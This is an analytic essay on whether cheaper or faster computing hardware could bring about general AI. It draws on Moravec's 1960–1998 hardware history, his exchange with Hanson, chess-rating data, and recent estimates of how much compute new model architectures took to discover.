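# Computing power, access to AI experiments, and whether faster hardware could lead to general intelligence

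## Two claims about computing power

Present-day artificial intelligence depends on very large amounts of arithmetic. A learning system such as a language model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer works through examples, compares the system's output with the output its makers want, and changes the numbers slightly each time. The cost of this arithmetic largely determines who can build such a system and how many designs they can try. Researchers call the amount of computation available or used "compute".

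Compute has been getting cheaper for about a century, and people draw two conclusions from this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The access claim is that if computation became many times cheaper, many more groups could test their own architectures (the structural designs of learning systems, as distinct from their size and training data), and someone would find the way to AGI sooner. The sufficiency claim is that enough hardware would produce general intelligence more or less by itself, without any new idea.

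Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, came close to the access claim when he wrote that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable". The closest current view to the sufficiency claim is probably the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei thinks that clever techniques matter very little and that only about seven things matter much. Hardware alone would supply at most two of the seven he lists, which are raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working as everything grows, and two items related to numerical stability.

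In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. His claim also depends on having those methods, not on hardware alone.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Hardware can be necessary for general intelligence without being enough for it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone has written the software. That hardware could exist for years without producing general intelligence. Some people think we are already in this situation. According to the forum post *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher Steve Byrnes and the post's own author have each estimated that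 a current high-end personal computer could probably run an AGI. Nobody can check these estimates without the missing software, so the figures deserve little weight, but they do show that someone can believe hardware is abundant and still consider the problem unsolved.

A defender of the sufficiency claim could reply that having enough hardware to run an AGI does not mean having enough to produce one. Running a finished system may take far less computation than training it, and training it may take far less than searching blindly for a design that works. The reply is fair, but it changes the claim into one about a much larger quantity of hardware, and it assumes that somebody knows how to set up the search. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models compute as a main determinant of what an AI system can do, but it also cautions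 that large training runs are a hard engineering problem and that having the compute does not guarantee a powerful model.

The access claim can also fail however cheap hardware becomes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the start-up SSI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the bottlenecks in research include having ideas and being able to carry them out, which takes both compute and engineering. He said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to produce convincing results, whereas now there are "more companies than ideas". If he is right about the present, cheaper hardware would mostly let more people test ideas that others are already testing. However, he has a stake in this view, because SSI has much less money than its largest rivals and needs ideas to count for more than budgets.

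The two claims conflict in one respect. The access claim depends on there being something left to discover. If hardware were sufficient, it would hardly matter how many groups could afford to experiment, because one buyer with a large enough budget could build general intelligence alone.

### Units and terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total number of operations a job takes, and FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs per second. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes the two because a shortage of either can limit research. Testing a new training method may take many operations in total, while testing a new way of dividing work among chips may take hardly any but require many chips at once.

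When only the total amount of computation matters, a slower machine can do the same work by running longer. A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²¹ FLOP in about twelve days, and a machine a tenth as fast needs about four months. Older writing, such as Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), measures speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) instead. An instruction may compare numbers or move one, so MIPS do not convert strictly into FLOP/s.

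A training run is one complete pass of the training process, from untrained numbers to a working model. Newspapers usually write about the final run, which produces the released model. Research compute is the computation used for experiments before that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure dollars rather than operations (experiments tend to leave chips idle more often). By these estimates, the price of a well-known model's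 final run understates the price of finding out how to make it by a factor of four to ten.

OpenAI belongs to the frontier, a word for the most capable systems at a given date and for the companies that build them.

Price-performance is how much computing speed a dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a GPU, a chip that performs many calculations at once and does most of the computation in AI training. The measure uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, but real training achieves much less. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% of the peak for ordinary training.

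AGI is the least settled of these terms, and the choice of definition can affect the argument. Brian's *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* quotes the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which defines AGI as AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Because this definition includes cost, a fall in hardware prices could turn an existing but unaffordable system into an AGI even if nobody had learned anything new. The sufficiency claim would then be true only because of how AGI was defined. Sutskever objects that a human being would not count as an AGI under the usual notion, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need on the job. He has in mind a system that can learn any job. Whether hardware alone could produce that is a different question from whether it could produce a system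 that already knows every job.

### Cheaper chips, faster chips and larger budgets

People say "more compute" when they mean any of three things, and only one of them does what the access claim needs.

Chips can get cheaper relative to their performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66%. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

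Chips can also get faster. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed has risen by 36% a year. A chip with twice the speed at twice the price has the same price-performance. Its owner benefits by waiting half as long for a result, but nobody new can afford to take part. In practice, speed and price-performance have improved together. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so Epoch AI estimates that it gives about 37 times the performance per dollar. The higher purchase price would be a serious obstacle for a small group, but it can rent a chip instead. Denain and Wu estimate that an earlier Nvidia chip rents for roughly $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

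Larger budgets account for most of the growth that makes headlines. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year. Some of the extra money pays for longer training runs. These have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI credits them with about a third of the growth since 2018. Most of the extra money buys more chips. The leading AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

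This kind of growth does not widen access. In Epoch AI's dataset of such machines, companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The world's total AI computing power grew enormously over those years, but a university group may have seen little of the increase.

### The access claim in four links

Suppose that testing an architecture takes an experiment costing $1 million. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by working out how many FLOP a chip really delivers in an hour, dividing the job by that number, and multiplying by the hourly rent:

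$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

If their chip rents for $2 an hour, the $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours. Running at a quarter of its peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the chip performs about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. If the price of computation falls a thousandfold, the same computation costs $1,000, and a student could afford an experiment that once needed a company or a large grant. That fall takes about 17 years if computation per dollar grows 49% a year, and 26 years at the slower rate Barnett uses, about 30% a year.

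All this holds only if the experiment stays the same size. If the computation needed for a convincing test has also grown a thousandfold, the test still costs $1 million. Barnett found that the experiments behind new methods were growing faster than price-performance.

The fall in price also helps everyone else. Whoever still has $1 million can now run a thousand of the old experiments, or one that is a thousand times as large. Pilz and colleagues call the newcomers' gain the access effect and the gain at any fixed budget the performance effect. They conclude that large spenders usually keep their lead while capabilities spread to others. One of their examples is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better hardware accounts for only a small part of that drop. By their figures, hardware price-performance doubles about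 every two years, which makes a factor of four over the period, while better methods halve the computation required every nine months, which makes a factor of about forty. So the lower price for newcomers is largely due to earlier discoveries. The access claim concerns whether the part due to hardware leads to further discoveries.

For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. The price of computation falls.
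2. More groups can therefore afford an informative experiment, one whose result tells them whether an architecture is worth pursuing.
3. These groups try different things.
4. What they find works at full scale.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and their effects multiply, so a partial failure in one reduces the benefit and a complete failure in any one eliminates it. As an invented example, suppose ten groups are each working on a different idea, and cheaper computation brings in ninety more groups. If nine in ten of the newcomers repeat what somebody else is doing, the number of distinct ideas rises only from ten to nineteen, though the number of groups has grown tenfold. If half of the nine new ideas have too small an effect or are too fragile to survive in a large system, the gain is smaller still.

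The fall in price is the best documented of the four. On variety, Sutskever thinks the success of simply enlarging existing systems "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone began to do the same thing. He is describing a problem of fashion and incentives, which cheaper chips would not obviously fix.

Patel, the interviewer, objected that people adopted the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, only gradually, as it proved itself at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with fifty ideas and less hardware than its rivals could tell which one was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI has enough compute to convince itself and anyone else, because its rivals must spend so much of theirs on serving customers and on product features. That may be right for a company that has raised $3 billion, but it doesn't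 apply to a group with $1,000, which may well find something and then need a frontier company to test whether it matters. Barnett notes that confirming an innovation at scale often takes much more computation than the work that introduced it.

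## What AI research did with cheaper computers, 1960 to 1998

The price of computation has already fallen more than a thousandfold within the history of AI research, which provides a past case for testing the access claim. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 1998 essay on hardware and the brain that AI programs improve about as fast as their makers get faster computers. He wrote that general computing power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs barely moved from 1 MIPS.

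### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1950s only a few centres did AI research, but they had the largest computers of the day, commonly the IBM 704, a vacuum-tube machine. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their funders, but the US government kept supporting the field because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had alarmed it. This support was moderate, enough to buy medium-sized machines such as the PDP-1 and PDP-6 from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

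Support for military-related research dropped sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and for most of the 1970s AI researchers made do with the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. Stanford's AI laboratory got a somewhat faster KL-10 late in the decade, but only as a gift from DEC for helping with the design. Funding recovered a little in the early 1980s, but more groups had to share it, and many of them bought DEC's VAX, which provided 1 MIPS for about $100,000. A few years later a Sun-3 workstation gave a single researcher about 1 MIPS for $10,000, and by 1990 a low-end personal computer did the same for $1,000.

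Moravec's appendix lists prices and speeds for these machines and many others:

| Machine | Year | Price when new | Price in 1997 dollars | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1955 | $2,000,000 | $10,300,000 | 0.05 |
| DEC PDP-1 | 1960 | $150,000 | $710,000 | 0.12 |
| DEC PDP-10 | 1968 | $500,000 | $2,190,000 | 0.66 |
| DEC KL-10 | 1975 | $500,000 | $1,290,000 | 2.3 |
| DEC VAX 11/780 | 1977 | $200,000 | $464,000 | 1.0 |
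| Sun-3 | 1986 | $10,000 | $14,100 | 2.05 |
| Dell 320LX | 1990 | $2,900 | $3,570 | 12.5 |
| Gateway G6-200 | 1997 | $2,950 | $2,950 | 350 |

Speeds varied more than "1 MIPS" suggests. Moravec credits the IBM 704 with "a good fraction of a MIPS", but in his appendix it ran at about a twentieth of a MIPS, and the Sun-3 was nearly forty times as fast. Speeds leveled off only with the PDP-10. Over the eighteen years from that machine to the Sun-3, computers for AI became about three times as fast, and their price fell by a factor of 155 after inflation.

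The 100,000-fold figure fits Moravec's data only if it means computation per dollar, which rose about 150,000-fold between the IBM 7090 of 1959 and the Dell of 1990. The fastest machine he lists, the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985, was about 2,500 times as fast as the 7090. A laboratory able to keep buying the largest computer available would have had several hundred MIPS at the end of the 1980s.

MIPS are a crude unit for such comparisons. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the essay, objected that the result depends heavily on the test program and the machine's design. Moravec answered that the tests he used for recent computers usually agreed to within a factor of two, but the figures for older ones are less certain. A reader commenting on The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) considers the VAX's rating of 1 MIPS a gross overestimate. The same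 reader remembers computers getting cheaper but not faster in the ten years after the KL-10, and says that the workstations at the end of that period only got back to the KL-10's speed on Lisp, the usual programming language of AI. This is one user's memory, but it agrees with Moravec on the main point.

### Where the savings went

In a chapter of his book, Moravec put the typical AI machine at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 in the late 1980s and a few thousand dollars after that. (His essay has the field leaving the most expensive machines behind somewhat earlier.) The money available for a machine fell about as fast as the price of computation. Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, a captioned chart from the same book, added that the number of machines rose while funding fell, so that dilution absorbed the gains. The arithmetic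 is simple:

$$\text{speed per machine} = \frac{\text{hardware budget}}{\text{number of machines}} \times \text{computation per dollar}$$

If computation per dollar rises a thousandfold and the same budget buys a thousand times as many machines, each machine is no faster than before, but more people can use one. Speed also stays the same if the budget falls a thousandfold and the number of machines doesn't change, but then access doesn't grow. Moravec says that the budget shrank and the number of machines grew, but he gives no totals for either, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the freeze.

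Moravec had argued in an earlier essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, that the electronics of the time could supply more power than researchers had. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recalls his 1974 estimate that a million single-chip computers might be connected within about ten years, for a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for this. Many of his colleagues did not think they needed it either. His own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were sufficient and that theory was lacking. Moravec's essay accordingly attributes the freeze mainly to necessity but partly to habit. The Dell in the table is some evidence of habit, since a researcher in 1990 could already buy it for $2,900 and get more than ten times the speed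 at which Moravec says the field was stuck.

### The thaw after 1990

Around 1990 the price of a typical AI machine stopped falling, because at a few thousand dollars it was already low enough. After that, improvements in computation per dollar made the machines faster. According to Moravec, the power available to individual AI and robotics programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his chart, extends the line to 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

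Between the Dell of 1990 and the Gateway of 1997, personal computers costing about $3,000 became 28 times as fast, doubling in speed about every year and a half. The rest of the 500-fold rise presumably came from researchers replacing machines that were already out of date.

Moravec, who worked on robot vision, matched computer speeds to what vision programs could do. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background, in real time. At 10 MIPS, it could follow complicated grey patches, which was good enough for guided bombs and early self-driving vans. At 100 MIPS, it could follow a road, as the experimental Navlab vehicles did on long trips. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a coarse awareness of the three-dimensional space around it, and cited several existing programs, including his own, as examples.

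These are the speeds needed to work in real time, but a slower computer can do the same work with a delay. Moravec estimated that finding three-dimensional objects in clutter takes 10,000 MIPS, yet people had already demonstrated it at 10 MIPS by letting the program run for about an hour. Slow hardware let researchers develop and demonstrate the idea but made it tedious to improve, because a researcher who waits an hour for each result can't try many variations. At 10,000 MIPS, the wait would be about four seconds.

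In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. The run took five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. It would have taken nearly five years on a 1 MIPS machine, and hardly anyone would have started it without knowing that it would find a proof.

Faster machines also changed which methods were worth using. At 1 MIPS the best vision programs were carefully crafted by hand, so a researcher comparing hand-made and learned detectors on a VAX might well have concluded that learning was the worse method. At 100 MIPS a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses, with more adjustable numbers than a programmer could set, and learning worked better. The good programs for reading printed text in the late 1980s ran on 10 MIPS machines and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once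 computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, a speech recognition program that ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits. It could handle arbitrary English speakers and a vocabulary of several thousand words, using word detectors it had learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

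This is suggestive evidence for Moravec's thesis, but it has an obvious weakness, because the people with 100 MIPS machines also had the programs of the 1990s and everything the field had learned since the 1960s. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson later puzzled over why algorithms seem to have improved at roughly the same rate as hardware. If they did, a chart would show performance rising with machine speed whichever of the two caused the improvement. Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator on the essay, pointed to the fifth-generation project, which had promised machines that performed a great many logical inferences per second, and said that not much had come of it. Separating the two causes would require running new programs on old machines, which somebody has done in chess.

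### Chess, where programmers had the big machines

Computer chess was an exception to the freeze because a win was worth millions of dollars in free advertising. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored it at various times, and some of the supercomputers that played in tournaments were being tested before delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories. From 1956 to 1997, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 (hopeless play) to over 2,700 (the level of the world champion). Moravec attributes the improvement to a handful of good ideas found by trial and error among many bad ones, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

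Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 256 special chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue as equivalent to a 3 million MIPS computer for chess. It ran at about 1,000 MIPS for everything else.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) later measured this relationship across 31 observations of chess programs in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Ten times as much computation was associated with 242 more points of Elo rating, the standard scale of playing strength, and differences in computation accounted for 88% of the variation in rating. At that rate, Moravec's ten-million-fold increase would correspond to about 1,700 points, most of the 1,900 that the programs gained, and each further 242 points requires ten times as much computation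 as the last.

However, programming skill improved alongside computation over those decades, so a correlation of this kind overstates the effect of computation by including gains from better programming. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the recent chess program Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's rating on a 486 personal computer from 1994. The post estimates that better algorithms were worth about a hundredfold increase in computation, or ten years of hardware progress. A champion-level program could therefore have run on a desktop three years before Deep Blue's victory if anyone had known how to write it. Deep Blue got there first by using a supercomputer to make up for cruder methods, an option that a small group with a cheap machine did not have.

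Moravec suspected similar exceptions in intelligence gathering and oil exploration, where the work was valuable enough to justify the largest computers, but it was secret and he had no results to show. Geologists map rock layers by sending shock waves through them, and Thompson and colleagues report that three-dimensional mapping became possible by 1982, as computation grew cheaper. At BP, a tenfold increase in computation was later associated with a drilling success rate 43 percentage points higher, after they adjusted for the easy wells running out. But they could use only one of the four companies they looked at, and BP's computing figures start around 1999, after Moravec's freeze had ended.

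### Many more groups, and a field that marked time

This history is awkward for the access claim. Between 1960 and 1990, cheaper computers widened access to AI research, as expected under the claim. Work that had once required one of a few centres with a multi-million-dollar machine became possible for many groups, and by the mid-1980s individual researchers had their own computers. Yet Moravec writes that AI "marked time" during those decades, and that progress resumed when existing groups got faster machines.

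A defender of the access claim could say that the decades were not wasted, because earlier research supplied the ideas that succeeded in the 1990s. Moravec himself describes those successes as seeds, long written off as barren, that were finally sprouting. This fits Sutskever's remark about the good ideas and small computers of the 1990s. If so, wider access did add ideas, but researchers could not tell from experiments at 1 MIPS which ideas were good. The second link in the access argument, that more groups can afford an *informative* experiment, would then have failed even though many more groups could afford an experiment.

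It is also uncertain how far the computing power used in AI research stood still between 1960 and 1990. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the total computation used to train milestone learning systems and found that it doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2009. At that rate it would have grown about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, in line with computation per dollar. This is limited evidence, because the estimate rests on only 19 systems spread over 57 years. A trend line fitted to so few points can easily miss a pause, and milestone systems may have had unusually good hardware.

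Still, both accounts can be right, because Moravec tracked the speed of the machine and Sevilla and colleagues counted total operations. The line they fitted starts at about 30,000 operations, roughly a second of work even for a 1950s computer, so the totals could grow a great deal just by running programs longer. Cheap machines made longer runs easier. If thirty people shared a PDP-10, each had on average a thirtieth of its 0.66 MIPS, and someone with their own Sun-3 had nearly a hundred times as much. Moravec recalled running learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks, over holidays.

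This weakens his explanation. If computation per researcher grew a good deal during the freeze and the field still made little progress, perhaps it lacked something other than computing power.

### Hanson's two questions

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (March 1998), the economist Robin Hanson began by asking whose computer determines the pace of AI progress. Moravec had compared the supercomputers of 1960 with the typical workstations of 1990. If progress depends on the median researcher's machine, Hanson argued, firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest would greatly speed it up. If it depends on the most powerful machine that any AI researcher can use, Moravec needed to show how powerful that machine was between 1960 and 1990, and he had not.

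Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer, and that the cheap special-purpose substitutes, such as the Connection Machine, had mostly disappointed. Pooling equipment by taking it from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have made each of those sites' computers a hundred times as powerful, "about a seven year advantage". (The seven-year figure is right if power doubles every year. At the two-year doubling that he reports for the 1960s and 1970s, the advantage would have been about thirteen years.) But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%.

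Hanson noticed that this does not rescue the argument, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers still leaves each of them with ten times as much. By Moravec's logic, progress should still have sped up. Moravec did not endorse the plan. He said he was sure that other bottlenecks would take over in extreme cases, such as a few researchers being given an enormous computer overnight, but that under current circumstances computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". This concession limits his general law to conditions near those of 1998, so we cannot use the history of the freeze to predict what a sudden thousandfold change would do.

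Hanson also asked whether Moravec's examples, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, were representative of AI research. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields, Hanson said, because they thought a lack of computer power was holding back progress there. They had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much their programs knew about the world, and they attributed slow progress on those problems to the amount of knowledge that people had to write down. If they were right, Moravec's examples don't imply that faster machines would have helped them.

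Moravec answered that these researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought, when most of intelligence is unconscious and needs both vast computation and "terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether he therefore granted that faster hardware might not speed up the acquisition of that knowledge. In his next message, Moravec returned to the pacing factor and did not quite answer the question.

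He had a better reply in his own essay. Sphinx II learned how words sound by processing recordings, which would have been impractical at 1 MIPS, so what looks like a shortage of knowledge may sometimes be a shortage of computation. This reply is only partial, because thousands of volunteers at Carnegie Mellon still had to speak the examples, however fast the computer was.

### A thousand researchers or ten

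A few days later Moravec tried to make his intuition precise. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and that a fully supported workstation costs the same. In year 1 the workstation delivers 100 MIPS, and AI with full human performance requires 100 million MIPS (his estimate for the brain). He also assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every year, and that in any one year twice the money buys twice the power. The budget is $200 million a year, enough for 1,000 researchers with a workstation each.

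If each researcher has $m$ times the baseline computer, the wait in years is the number of doublings still needed:

$$T = \log_2\frac{10^8}{100\,m} \approx 19.9 - \log_2 m$$

In Moravec's calculation, $m$ is 1 with 1,000 researchers, and AI arrives in year 20. Cutting half of the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest moves the date up to year 19. With 125 researchers, each has eight times the baseline computing power, and AI arrives in year 17. With ten, each has a $10 million supercomputer, a hundred times the baseline, and AI arrives in year 14.

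He said that he would use the money from the firings to buy hardware, but his multiples of 2, 8 and 100 include only each remaining researcher's share of the original $100 million for computers, not the salaries of those fired. If those salaries also go to hardware, each of $N$ remaining researchers gets $2000/N - 1$ times the baseline, or 3, 15 and 199 times.

| Researchers | Moravec's multiple | Moravec's year | Multiple with saved salaries | Corrected time in years | Researcher-years of work, on Moravec's dates |
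|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 19.9 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 18.3 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 15 | 16.0 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 199 | 12.3 | 140 |

The correction gains a year at most, because in this model the effect of money is logarithmic. Doubling everyone's hardware saves only one year, since computing power would double in a year anyway. Moravec treated this as practical advice. When another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody should immediately spend $20 million or more on a supercomputer for AI, Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that he would rather work patiently towards AI around 2020 than campaign for a crash project that might bring it a few years closer.

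The last column shows a problem with the model. The dates hold only if the remaining researchers can make all the necessary discoveries in time, a condition that Moravec stated for each of the smaller groups. Ten researchers would have to do in 14 years what a thousand did in 20, with less than a hundredth of the total working time. Faster computers would make each of them more productive, but the model doesn't specify by how much. It also includes no benefit from having more researchers, so it cannot represent the access claim.

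Moravec himself did not think the ten researchers would succeed, because they could not get through enough trial and error in so short a time. Information technology had advanced quickly, he wrote, because hundreds of thousands of workers had made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones, and much of that depended on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is close to the access claim, although his history counts against it. His history and his point about luck are consistent if an attempt's chance of success depends on the power of the computer. During the freeze the field made more and more attempts, but on his account each attempt at 1 MIPS had very little chance of success.

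Hanson replied the same day that this was the start of a model. To be complete, it needed to specify how many trials AI requires, what each one costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He thought a production function would be better still, meaning a formula for the rate of successful trials given the speed of the machines and the number of people. Combined with a forecast of hardware prices, it could be used to work out the best research plan. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

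## How much computation it takes to discover a new architecture

Hanson wanted to know how much computation each trial takes. Nobody can say for AI research as a whole, but Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the computation used to develop 36 successful ideas. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, and were used in Meta's Llama 3, in DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or in the earlier models on which these two build.

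Barnett chose these models because they were the best open models (ones anyone can download) when they came out, and because their makers described the training in detail. He listed ideas that the makers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cite them. For each idea, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations, which are runs that leave out one component to see whether it mattered. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips in TFLOP/s (10¹² FLOP/s).

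For the transformer, the total comes to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. The H100, a more recent Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it does useful work at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, one of them could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in little more than a day:

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}}{4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 100{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{hours}$$

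The assumed speed is 40% of the peak, which is above the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu consider ordinary, but a careful programmer can reach it. A run of nanochat, a small open training program, performed 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 10,949 seconds, according to a log in its documentation hosted by Mintlify. On eight H100s, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, achieved partly through low-precision arithmetic. At a quarter of the peak, the transformer experiments would take 45 hours.

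The same conversion works for other entries in Barnett's list:

| Idea | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Original hardware (TFLOP/s) | Time on one H100 | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 6 hours | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 28 hours | 3.5 hours |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 4 days | 12 hours |
| ZeRO | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 | – | – |
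| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 18 days | 2 days |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,200 | 55 days | 7 days |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | unknown | 9 years | 1.2 years |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | unknown | 12 years | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | unknown | 30 years | 3.8 years |

Byte-pair encoding splits text into common fragments, and RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. FlashAttention and grouped-query attention reduce the memory traffic of attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier text. DeepSeekMoE uses only part of the network for each word, and multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several words at once.

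ZeRO spreads the working data of a training run over many chips so that each has less to store. The mathematics stays the same, so its developers did not need a full training run to check that a model still learned. A few passes were enough, but running them required a cluster as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 ideas took a negligible number of operations, most of them because they also left the mathematics unchanged.

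### What a small group could have found

Barnett asked whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting researchers' computation, and concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow it much. A limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 ideas, as would a limit of eight H100s. These figures suggest that a group with a modest budget could have made about half of the discoveries.

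That overstates what the small group could do, because it would face both limits at once. GPT-2 took roughly 1.5 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 19 to 21 of the ideas in Barnett's table fall below that. This includes the nine with negligible operations, and at least five of those needed more than eight H100s. Only eleven to fourteen ideas, about a third, meet both conditions. Barnett had hardware figures for just 23 of the 36 ideas, and lacked them for nine of the eleven that took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s would need at least seven months for any of those eleven.

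Eight of the 36 ideas are changes of architecture. The four published by 2021, including the transformer, each took less than 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 16 days on one H100. The four published since then each took between 1.9 × 10²¹ and 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. So the evidence that new architectures take little computation to discover comes mostly from the older ones. Of all 36 ideas, eight are from 2024, and each of those took at least as much computation as training GPT-2.

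### Requirements that double in less than a year

Barnett left out the nine ideas with negligible operations and found that the number of operations behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), doubling about every nine months. The speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76), doubling about every eleven months. Both rates are faster than the rate at which computation is getting cheaper.

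If both trends continue to 2028, Barnett projects that the median innovation will require 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware capable of 10⁶ TFLOP/s, or around 1,000 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s each, 1,000 chips would finish the experiments in about 29 days, while a group with eight chips would need almost ten years. Both amounts are 10 to 100 times smaller than what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

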